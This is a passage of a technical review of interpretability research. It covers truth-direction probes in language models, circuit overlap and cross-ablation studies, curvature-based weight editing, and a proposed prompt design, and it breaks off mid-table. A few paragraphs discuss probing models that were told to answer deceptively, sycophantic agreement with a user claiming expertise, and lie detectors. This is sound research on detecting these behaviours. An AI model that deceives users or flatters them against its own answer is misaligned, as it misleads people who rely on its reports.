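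In the simple model above, these shares are proportional to |t_P|² and |t_G|², so they predict the reversal. At layer 7, the gap for negated statements is proportional to 0.1 − 0.38, or −0.28, so the labels are reversed. The gap is about zero at layer 12 and positive in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how it represents truth.

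They also say that early probes mostly capture surface features such as polarity, but that can't be quite right, because every F1 statement is negated. A probe that detected only polarity would give them all similar scores, and its AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires information about whether the city and the country belong together, which could be a recalled fact or just a strong association between "Paris" and "France".

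The model therefore seems to register the match between city and country before it takes the negation into account, which fits the view that negation modifies recall in progress. The depth also fits, since the general direction catches up at layer 12 and is ahead by layer 16, and removing the negation direction that Yoon and colleagues identified had its largest effect at layer 13 of the same model. So far the two findings agree only in depth. Removing the negation direction at layer 13 and checking whether a truth probe's labels for negated statements become reversed again in later layers could connect them.

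### Does consistency depend on the model?

Bao and colleagues argued that the failure on negated statements lies in weak models, not in the probes. For each of the six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
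| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and Instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but anything better than chance counts as a success, and Bao and colleagues used only one layer in each model. They chose the layer where true and false statements differed most, which was layer 12 or 13 in all but the two largest models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general and polarity-dependent directions are about equally strong there, so small differences between topics could decide whether a probe transfers. A probe from a few layers later might transfer on all six. Weaker models may never reach that stage, or they may reach it in later layers. Comparing models across all their layers would show which.

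### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them in Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes did better than chance on both, but worse on "or" than on "and" for three of the six topics. Such transfer to compound statements may not show that the model computes logical relations.

The weaker probe result for "or" may arise because the model fails to work out whether those statements are true, rather than because of how it represents truth. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when asked directly whether statements were true, was right about 97% of affirmative statements, 94% of negated ones and 93% of those with "and", but only 53% of those with "or". If a model hasn't worked out whether a statement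 is true, a probe has no correct verdict to find. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached 90% on "or", so it would be a better model for testing probes on these statements.

Even a perfect AUROC on both kinds would not show that the model understands the connectives. Suppose a probe's score simply rises with the number of true parts:

| Connective | True parts in true statements | True parts in false statements |
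|---|---|---|
| and | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| or | 1 or 2 | 0 |

In each row, every true statement has more true parts than every false one, so the AUROC is 1 even though the probe treats "and" and "or" alike. Mixing the two sets would reveal this, because "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain" is false and the same sentence with "or" is true, but both have one true part.

Bürger and colleagues found that two directions captured most of the truth-related variation, even when they included compound statements and German translations. But after they removed both directions from the activations, a probe trained on simple statements about cities could still tell true from false statements about cities, though not about other topics. When they added statements with "and" to its training data, it worked again on compound statements about other topics. The activations must therefore contain truth-related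 information outside the two main directions that compound statements share across topics.

### Counting and arithmetic

Recalling where a city is takes fewer steps than counting how many of five cities are in Germany. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for F0 to F3 became almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while those for F4, F5 and arithmetic reached their best results much later. In F3, "exactly 2" of two cities means both, so the model only has to check two facts and doesn't need to count. Results on F3 followed those on F2, which suggests the model used this shortcut.

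Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list and found that performance was no longer near-perfect with three cities, where the shortcut stops working. It declined little further with four and five. Performance was even lower when probes were transferred. At layer 25, a probe trained on F4 had an AUROC of 0.82 on F4, but one trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three.

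Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to do the task can't explain why the probe fails to transfer, since a probe trained on F4 statements can tell which are true. But that probe scores only 0.82, and they didn't check how often the model itself judged the statements correctly. The harder statements are also longer. The experiment shows that a probe for simple facts becomes unreliable once a model has to keep track of intermediate results, but not whether the model represents truth differently in these cases or just miscounts.

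Transfer from easy arithmetic to facts was much better. At layer 25, a probe trained on single operations such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on tasks F0 to F2.

### Asking whether a statement is correct

In most of these experiments, the model processes a bare statement without being asked whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the probe directions found with this prompt were almost at right angles to those found with bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy on F0 and F1 at some layers when the question was present.

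The question also changed transfer between tasks. With it, and with other instructions to give a verdict, probes trained on one or two arithmetic operations reached average AUROCs of 1.0 and 0.96 on F0 to F2. Without an instruction, transfer from two operations was weak. In the Gemma-2 models, mainly transfer from counting to simple facts improved.

Control prompts suggest that the effect requires both a question about correctness and a place to answer it. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. With "Answer:" after a nonsensical opening, "Green table running bright", the directions shifted but transfer between tasks didn't improve. Changing the colon after "Answer" to a full stop made little difference.

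That suggests the probe may detect a planned answer such as "yes" or "true", as with validity and plausibility. Poulis and colleagues don't test this explanation. A correct sum and a correct fact lead to the same kind of answer, so such a probe would transfer well between them even if the model represents their truth differently.

When a model is told to answer deceptively, it is hard to tell whether a probe detects the truth of a statement or the planned answer. When Long and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to assess statements incorrectly, it gave the right answer to only 10% of affirmative ones. Probes trained under this instruction could still predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". Long and colleagues infer from this that the model keeps the factual information and changes only its choice of word later. But when nearly every answer is the opposite of the truth,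 a probe that predicts one can predict the other with its sign reversed, so accurate predictions don't show which of the two it detects.

Format also matters for practical lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on bare statements can generalise poorly to chat, even if its training data include both affirmative and negated statements.

### Five types of truth

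Facts about cities are only one kind of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at layer 33:

| Type | Example of a true or acceptable claim |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
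| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. |

Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the type of truth they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The model apparently represents whether a statement is true in much the same way for all five types.

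A model could judge the logical claims from memory, without drawing a conclusion from new premises. For example, it could recall from a textbook that implication is transitive, or that the contrapositive of "If P then Q" is "If not Q, then not P". The study also made its false claims by altering true ones, sometimes by inserting "not". Directly negated claims in this dataset are therefore normally false, which makes it a poor test of negation. The reversal that Bürger and colleagues explained appears only if a test also includes true negated statements.

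Probes trained on the five types transferred poorly to two situations, with AUROCs of about 0.55 on both. In the first, sycophancy, the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the user told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labelled true statements as lies because they violated the instruction. Because the instruction reverses the labels in the second situation, a probe that tracked only literal truth should score near 0 there, and one that tracked only obedience to the instruction should score near 1, so 0.55 fits neither explanation.

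### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it worked well on each, including sycophancy. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on single datasets don't detect it.

However, a joint probe can succeed without a shared representation. Suppose a model marks true facts along direction x and honest answers to experts along an unrelated direction y. A probe trained only on facts learns x and fails on answers to experts, while a probe trained on both learns x + y and works on each. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions could be combinations like this. Transfer between the five types of truth is better evidence of something shared, because those probes were tested on types they weren't trained on.

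To find specific directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets and trained a probe on each dataset separately. These probes still worked on their own datasets but fell to near chance on most others. In a separate experiment, after one type of truth was erased, probes for the other types stayed accurate on their own data, but some of their transfer to other data failed. They describe a spectrum that includes general directions, specific ones, and directions that work for only some types of truth.

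They also tested whether these directions affect Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Steering along the specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues note that steering changed the model's confidence more than its answers. The test also favours the specific directions, because all the questions are factual and most of those directions come from factual data. The general direction includes variation related to sycophancy, and steering along the direction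 specific to sycophancy reduced the difference even more.

The angle between two probes can be misleading as well. Ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in transfer between datasets. Ying and colleagues got 98% with a version that takes account of how the activations vary:

similarity(v, w) = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv · wᵀΣw)

Here v and w are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those statements, so we should expect it to predict transfer. The 70B model's activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes that differ in all the other directions can have a low cosine similarity and still give nearly the same scores. Poulis and colleagues found right angles between probes with and without a question, but these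 probes may differ less than the angles suggest. The loss of accuracy at some layers shows that part of the difference is real.

### How a premise changes the verdict

A probe's output for a statement also depends on the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tests this with school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and each is followed by the word "correct" or "incorrect". The probe then scores a proposed answer, "December" or "June".

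These are the average probabilities of truth from a probe in Llama2-7b that had seen no premises in training:

| Proposed answer | Premises called correct | Premises called incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78% | 59% |
| Wrong | 24% | 41% |

Calling the premises incorrect moved both verdicts towards 50%. This result lies between two extremes. The label should have made no difference if the model had relied only on its knowledge of New York, and it should have removed all the support that the premises gave the right answer if the model had fully accepted the prompt's claims. A comparison of two versions of OLMo-7B suggests that training a model to follow instructions makes its later layers more sensitive to the label.

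Unrelated premises, or random characters in their place, shifted this probe's output about as much on average as relevant premises did. The direction of a shift is therefore more informative than its size. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text but didn't remove it.

The researchers then tested whether the truth direction plays a causal role in Llama2-13b. Without changing the text, they shifted the activations at the end of each premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The probe's truth score for answers that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and its score for contradicted answers rose. This is some of the best evidence that a truth direction contributes to reasoning from a premise. But the intervention changed activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, so it may have worked by making "correct"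 resemble "incorrect". The experiment also measured the effect with the same truth direction rather than the model's own answers.

Some false statements in the prompt don't have this effect. Bao and colleagues put wrongly answered exam questions before a new question, and their probes did about as well as they did with correctly answered ones. Those examples were irrelevant to the new answer, unlike the facts about New York.

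### Same verdict, different computation

A model with a shared truth direction records the results of different checks in a similar form, but it may carry out the checks in different ways. For example, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe that transfers from arithmetic to facts can judge both 37 + 15 = 52 and "The city of Paris is in France." Yet the model can't look up every sum as it looks up a city's location, and the truth of a sum becomes readable several layers later than the truth of a simple fact. Different components could check sums and facts and write their results along the same direction.

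Failed transfer is also weak evidence that the tasks use separate computations. The probe may have learned a feature specific to its training data, the layer may be too early, or the model may lack the knowledge needed to answer. In one model, for example, transfer from affirmative to negated statements fails at layer 7 but succeeds in the middle layers.

The probes also test for a representation of truth, which a model may not need for the recall task. "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of" has no truth value until the model completes it, and the model could do that without judging whether the result is true. If the model does use a truth direction to choose its answer, removing that direction should affect the completion as well as the probe's output.

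Logic raises a further difficulty because a valid conclusion can be false, like "all pilots are blond" in the earlier syllogism. This conclusion should score low on a direction that tracks real-world truth and high on one that tracks what follows from the prompt. Ying and colleagues' logical claims can't distinguish these directions because the true ones are true in both senses.

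## What happens to one task when the components of another are removed?

Probes can show that a model records the results of two tasks in a similar form, but not that both tasks need the same components. To test that, researchers can find a circuit for each task. They can then count the components the two circuits share, run one task with only the other task's circuit active, or disable one circuit and check whether the model does worse on the other task. These tests can give different results, even in the same model.

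### Counting shared components

Component overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

overlap(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads, and the circuits for recall and negation contain 50 heads each. If both circuits were chosen at random, each recall head would have a 5% chance of also being in the negation circuit, so the two would share 2.5 heads on average. If they actually share 20, they contain 80 distinct heads, and the shared fraction is 20/80, or 0.25, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits.

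Some components take part in nearly everything a model does, so an overlap of 0.25, though far above chance, doesn't show that recall and negation share mechanisms specific to those two tasks. If 15 of the 20 shared heads also belong to the circuits for addition, rhyming and every other task, only 5 could link recall to negation in particular. Without the 15, each circuit has 35 heads and the overlap falls to 5/65, or 0.08. Researchers therefore need to compare the overlap with that between unrelated tasks, as well as with that between random circuits.

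Overlap also depends on the size of the circuits. A circuit of 10 heads that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 has an overlap of only 0.1. Large circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a quarter of a model's components have an expected overlap of about 0.14.

### Running one task on another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. Researchers run the model on a clean prompt, such as "France, whose capital,", but replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupted prompt, such as "Italy, whose capital,". The score here is the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Let m be the model's normal score on the clean prompt, m₀ its score on the corrupted prompt, and m_C its score when only the circuit processes the clean prompt. Then

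faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

If the normal score is 6, the corrupted score is −6 and another task's circuit gives −3, the faithfulness is 3/12, or 0.25.

Ablating a circuit tests whether another task depends on it, which is different from testing whether the circuit is sufficient for that task. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if the model can compute the same answer another way.

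### Ten tasks in five models

In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) used both measures to test whether language models separate grammar from knowledge and reasoning, as the human brain seems to. They studied Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. Five of their tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional, such as naming a country's capital. To find the main circuit for each task, they ranked the connections between components by estimated effect and kept the smallest number that reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

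The circuits contained between 0.4% and 4.8% of a model's connections on average. The median overlap between two tasks' circuits was 0.11, compared with less than 0.02 for most simulated random circuits. But formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another (0.15) than with functional tasks (0.11), so the models don't seem to have a single set of connections for grammar.

Only closely related tasks had much overlap. Naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to had an overlap of 0.43. Three tasks that retrieve something from the prompt, such as an object's colour or the contents of a box, had an average overlap of 0.27. Overlap between naming capitals and retrieving something from the prompt was low, which fits the view that recalled answers and copied answers come from different sources.

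However, a low figure doesn't always mean different mechanisms. In Llama-3 8B, Hanna and colleagues compared three versions of the same task, in which the model has to produce a number greater than an earlier one. The versions used years, prices, and a rising sequence of numbers, and their circuits overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31.

Cross-task faithfulness separated the two groups more clearly. Its median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the groups, depending on the direction. All of these medians are low, so a typical circuit performs poorly on other tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits performed them well, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was sharper for circuits made of whole components or individual neurons.

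The two measures conflict most clearly on number comparison. In one version, Llama-3 8B continues "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18", and in another it continues "1842 < 18". The two circuits share very few connections, yet each performs the other's task well. Hanna and colleagues compare such results to degeneracy, the neuroscientific term for cases where several circuits can produce the same behaviour. They also note that a circuit can score well on another task because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. This would be a serious problem for negated prompts, where a circuit could appear faithful because it lacks the heads that favour the original answer.

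Every MLP was in every circuit, and 69% of the connections common to all circuits ran from one MLP to another. Hanna and colleagues call this the MLP backbone. It runs through all layers, so it can't just be an early stage that processes the input. When they excluded it, the median overlap between circuits fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

They also report that this exclusion shrank the circuits by at least half. That can't be right if they excluded only the connections common to all circuits, because two circuits that share at least half their connections would have an overlap of at least a third. They may have excluded every connection between the shared MLPs. Until it's clear which connections they excluded, the small change in overlap doesn't show how much the backbone contributes.

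The study directly covers only one of the four kinds of prompt, factual recall. One grammar task depends on a negative word, because "ever" can follow "No customer that the managers liked has" but not "The customer that the managers liked has", but this task doesn't require the model to reject a stored fact. The number task counts as formal reasoning, but it has no premises to draw a conclusion from.

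### Disabling one task's circuit during another

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports experiments that ablated each task's circuit and measured how much performance fell on every task. The experiments used five models with up to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", naming the person who receives an object, answering a multiple-choice question about colours given in the prompt, and answering multiple-choice science questions, with easy and hard questions as separate tasks.

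They used two fast approximations of activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate the effect of every attention head and MLP for each of 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt, they selected the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consists of the components selected for at least half of its prompts. They also built circuits from individual MLP neurons in the same way. They then set each circuit's outputs to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts per task.

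Consistency is the share of the components selected for one prompt that also belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani calculated

specificity gap = drop on task A after ablating A's circuit − average drop on task A after ablating the other tasks' circuits

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points. These are the results:

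| Circuit made of | Method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing a task's own attention heads and MLPs hurt its performance barely more than removing another task's. The neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for any one prompt. Mean ablation gave similar results.

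Earlier researchers often took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani mention a study of GPT-2 Medium which found that naming a recipient and naming an object's colour shared 78% of their attention heads. But Li and Subramani themselves found high overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, which casts doubt on this inference.

### Why the MLPs dominate

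The near-zero gap for EAP-IG is weaker evidence about the tasks than it seems, because circuits this large must overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, and its addition circuit contained 24 MLPs and no heads. Any two sets of 24 MLPs out of 26 share at least 22. Disabling such a circuit also removes nearly every MLP in the model, so any task would probably fail. RelP selected far fewer MLPs in the Gemma models, and the gap rose to about 13 points in one and 14 in the other. It stayed close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models.

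The controls have the same problem. Li and Subramani compared each ablation with removing random components from outside the circuit, matched in number and type. But only two MLPs lie outside the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B, and none in Llama-3.2-3B, so no random set could match these circuits. Some of the damage they attribute to losing important components may come from losing so many MLPs.

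The method used to find a circuit can also affect overlap more than the task does. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Overlap figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Hanna and colleagues' figure is much lower partly because they measured overlap in connections, and two circuits can include the same MLP but different connections to it.

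Li and Subramani got more informative results by splitting each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, using only the components they had selected for every prompt. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, but only 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Cross-ablation can therefore find task-specific components, at least for addition, once researchers set aside the shared ones.

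### When each prompt needs different neurons

Low consistency among neurons raises a different problem for research on recall. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with latents from sparse autoencoders. On prompts that ask who receives an object, ablating the 256 latents common to at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top latents for each prompt instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the common latents represent the prompt's template, while the latents that select the name differ between prompts.

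Factual recall may likewise use mostly different neurons for different facts, such as "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" for the Colosseum. A circuit found by averaging over hundreds of facts would then contain what the prompts have in common, such as their form, and miss the neurons that hold the individual facts. Comparing this circuit with one for negation would show whether the two kinds of prompt share a format, but not whether they retrieve facts in the same way. Comparing each plain prompt with the negated version of the same fact before averaging would avoid this problem.

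Li and Subramani's tasks don't test recall or logic well. The science questions require stored knowledge, but the corrupted prompts changed only the order of the answer options, so the method would mostly find components that choose the letter rather than recall the science. The Boolean expressions come closest to logical prompts and include "not". However, they have only two possible answers, and four of the five models got only 57% to 72% of them right. Ablating the circuit also did little more damage than ablating random components.

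### A claimed double dissociation of recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, made the comparison directly. They looked for layers, heads and neurons that were more active on recall questions or on reasoning questions, disabled each set, and measured accuracy on both kinds of question:

| Disabled components | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
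|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

This pattern has the form of a double dissociation. In the control, disabling the same number of other components, chosen at random, does little harm.

But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so each question accounts for 3.3 percentage points. The paper gives no accuracies before ablation, so it is uncertain whether the changes are in percentage points. If they are, the two large drops amount to four or five questions each. If an ablation changed five answers and was just as likely to correct an answer as to spoil it, all five would change in the same direction one time in 16.

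The researchers also used these questions to choose the components. They used cross-validation to check that this choice was stable, but they do not describe a separate set of questions for the ablations. The effects may therefore be smaller on new questions.

The recall and reasoning questions differ in more than whether they require reasoning. A typical recall question is "What is the capital of France?" Some of the reasoning questions are puzzles from linguistics competitions. In one, the model sees sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and must translate new sentences. The puzzle is much longer, contains unfamiliar words and needs a longer answer, so a component that handles any of these could be mistaken for a reasoning component. The puzzles also require the model to infer rules from examples rather than draw a conclusion from premises.

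Fartale and colleagues also used a better design, generating pairs of recall and reasoning questions from the same facts. In their example, the reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. But a model could answer without reasoning, by recalling that Paris is in Europe or copying the only continent in the prompt. The paper doesn't make clear how many of the 30 reasoning items were like this one and how many were puzzles. It also describes some items as counterfactual, but these are recall questions with altered names or relations and don't require the model to accept a false premise.

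The experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they don't support the abstract's claim of a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. The cross-validated results also don't support the paper's claim that recall happens in early layers and reasoning in later ones. In those results, the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18, and the 15 recall layers range from 3 to 25.

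At most, the study suggests that some components of one model matter more for short factual questions than for a mixture of puzzles and simple inferences. It is too small to show that recall and logic have separate circuits.

### Removing rarely used directions from the weights

An MLP can contribute to every task but use different parts of its weights for each. Ablating the whole MLP would hide this. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead removed only some directions from the weight matrices of OLMo-2 7B.

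They chose the directions by loss curvature, which measures how sharply the loss, or penalty for poor predictions, rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction that stores one memorised passage can have a high curvature for that passage and almost none for other text. If its curvature is 100 for one text in 1,000 and zero for the rest, its average is 0.1. A direction that helps a little with every text might have a curvature of 2 for each one, which gives it a higher average. Directions that serve a narrow purpose therefore end up near the bottom of the ranking when curvature is averaged over a large sample.

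To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues collected the activations that enter it and the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss responds to each output. Let vⱼ be the main directions of variation in the activations and μⱼ their strengths, and let uᵢ and λᵢ be the same for the gradients. The matrix can then be written as

W = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢᵀWvⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ

and the estimated curvature for each term is λᵢμⱼ. A term ranks high if inputs often vary along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to changes along uᵢ. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-ranking terms until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this to two of the three weight matrices in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25.

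The edited model kept very different shares of its original performance on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without the source text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model answered one set of trivia questions both with and without the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. The edit did more harm when the model had to recall the answer from its weights than when it could copy the answer from the page.

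Accuracy at recalling a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, but accuracy at recalling a country's largest city hardly changed. Accuracy generally fell more for rarer kinds of fact, although Merullo and colleagues ranked the relations by rarity only roughly, using results from an earlier OLMo model. Common facts may rely on directions that the model also uses for many other texts. A study limited to famous landmarks and capitals could therefore miss how a model recalls less familiar facts.

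Arithmetic performance fell more than factual recall, so the results don't fit a simple split between memory and reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. It may have lost memorised sums, or a precise method of calculation that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Either way, a study that grouped arithmetic and logic as "reasoning" would average two opposite results.

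### What the edit shows about logic and recall

The edit produced a single dissociation. Merullo and colleagues didn't find a second edit that harms logic and spares recall, so recall may just be more fragile than logic. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (lower is better) from 19.0 to 22.8.

Reporting scores as a percentage of original performance can also make a task with few possible answers look more robust than it is. Suppose a model gets 60% of true-or-false problems right and drops to 57% after an edit. It has kept 95% of its original score but lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing, which would get 50% right. A model that has to produce a name from memory gets almost nothing right by guessing, so its score can fall almost to zero. It would be fairer to compare how much of the advantage over guessing remains on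 each task.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound logic either. Merullo and colleagues give a Boolean problem as an example of better reasoning after the edit. The edited model correctly answered "False", but it wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true along the way.

The location of the edit limits what it shows about stored facts. The edit is in layers 23 to 25, in the last third of this 32-layer model, but in the standard account early MLPs add information about the subject to its vectors. The edit may have left that step intact and disturbed a later one, such as late MLPs boosting candidate answers. Comparing the subject's vectors before and after the edit, using the logit lens or patching, would show which step failed.

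Still, the result suggests how recall and logic could share components without sharing a mechanism. Both tasks could use the same MLP, with recall relying more on directions that matter for few other texts. This would also help explain why ablating whole MLPs shows so little specificity, while ablating individual neurons shows much more.

### Which pairs have researchers compared?

None of these four studies ran recall, negated, counterfactual and logical prompts through one model and ablated the components of each in turn. Four kinds of prompt make six pairs, and the evidence for most of them comes from other methods or from separate experiments:

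| Pair | Closest comparison | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and negation | Yoon and colleagues blocked what five heads read from the subject, on plain and negated prompts | Gemma 3 |
| Recall and counterfactual premise | Ortu and colleagues ablated two heads on prompts where a stored and a false answer compete | GPT-2 small |
| Recall and logic | Fartale and colleagues ablated two sets of components, and Merullo and colleagues edited weights | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OLMo-2 7B |
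| Negation and counterfactual premise | Separate studies found the same two suppressing heads on "opposites" and "Redefine" prompts | GPT-2 small |
| Negation and logic | Separate studies traced "not" and "opposites" to different heads | GPT-2 small |
| Counterfactual premise and logic | Steele and colleagues swapped subspaces between stated and inferred counterfactual colours | Qwen2.5-14B |

Of these studies, only the one by Fartale and colleagues ablated components chosen for each task and tested both tasks after each ablation, and it used just 60 questions. GPT-2 small, the model used in some of the comparisons, is too weak to perform some of the tasks reliably.

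A complete experiment would ablate the circuit for each of the four tasks in turn and measure the drop in performance on all four, giving 16 measurements. It would also ablate the circuit for an unrelated task, such as addition, as a control. If ablating the addition circuit lowered performance on negated prompts as much as ablating the recall circuit did, the drop would not show that negation depends on recall.

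## How should prompts be designed to separate the mechanisms?

Ablating four sets of components and testing each ablation on four tasks can separate the mechanisms only if the prompts differ in the operation they require and in as little else as possible. In most existing comparisons, the prompts differ in other ways too. For example, the negated prompts are much harder than the plain ones, or the reasoning questions are much longer than the recall questions. The design below avoids such differences. Several of its parts come from published studies, but nobody appears to have run the whole experiment.

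### Eight prompts

The design pairs each of four operations with each of two sources for the fact. The model either knows a real building's location from training or reads the location of an invented building, the Velmar Tower, in the prompt.

| Operation | Stored fact | Fact given in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The Eiffel Tower is very tall. The Eiffel Tower is indeed in the country of | The Velmar Tower is in France. The Velmar Tower is indeed in the country of | France |
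| Negated | The Eiffel Tower is very tall. The Eiffel Tower is not in the country of | The Velmar Tower is in France. The Velmar Tower is not in the country of | Any other country |
| Counterfactual premise | The Eiffel Tower is very tall. Suppose workers moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The Eiffel Tower would then be in the country of | The Velmar Tower is in France. Suppose workers moved the Velmar Tower to Rome. The Velmar Tower would then be in the country of | Italy |
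| Inference | The Eiffel Tower is very tall. Every landmark in France keeps its records in Peru, and every landmark in Italy keeps its records in Norway. The Eiffel Tower keeps its records in the country of | The Velmar Tower is in France. Every landmark in France keeps its records in Peru, and every landmark in Italy keeps its records in Norway. The Velmar Tower keeps its records in the country of | Peru |

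All eight prompts end with "in the country of" and take a country as the answer. The sentence about the Eiffel Tower's height makes the stored prompts about as long as the others without revealing the location. The invented name should have as many tokens as the real one, and it also ends the subject with the token "Tower".

A model's answer can also reveal a shortcut. On the inference prompt, a model that only recalls where the tower is would answer "France", and one that copies the last country it read would answer "Norway". On the prompt with a premise, reasoning would give "Italy", copying would give "Rome", and recall would give "France".

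On the plain prompt about the Velmar Tower, a model could answer correctly by copying the only country in the text. Half of these items should mention a second invented tower, this one in Italy, so that the model has to identify the right tower.

In both columns, the model needs the stored fact that Rome is in Italy to answer the prompts with a premise. Adding the sentence "Rome is in Italy" would remove this need but also let the model copy the answer. For facts about places, an answer that isn't in the prompt has to come from the weights. Both columns therefore involve stored facts, but they differ in where the tower's original location comes from.

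### Scoring an effect instead of an answer

Because strong recall hurts a model on negated prompts, an ablation that destroys recall could appear to improve negation. To avoid this, researchers can give each prompt a partner that differs in one detail and measure how far that detail moves the model's preference:

| Task | First version | Second version | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
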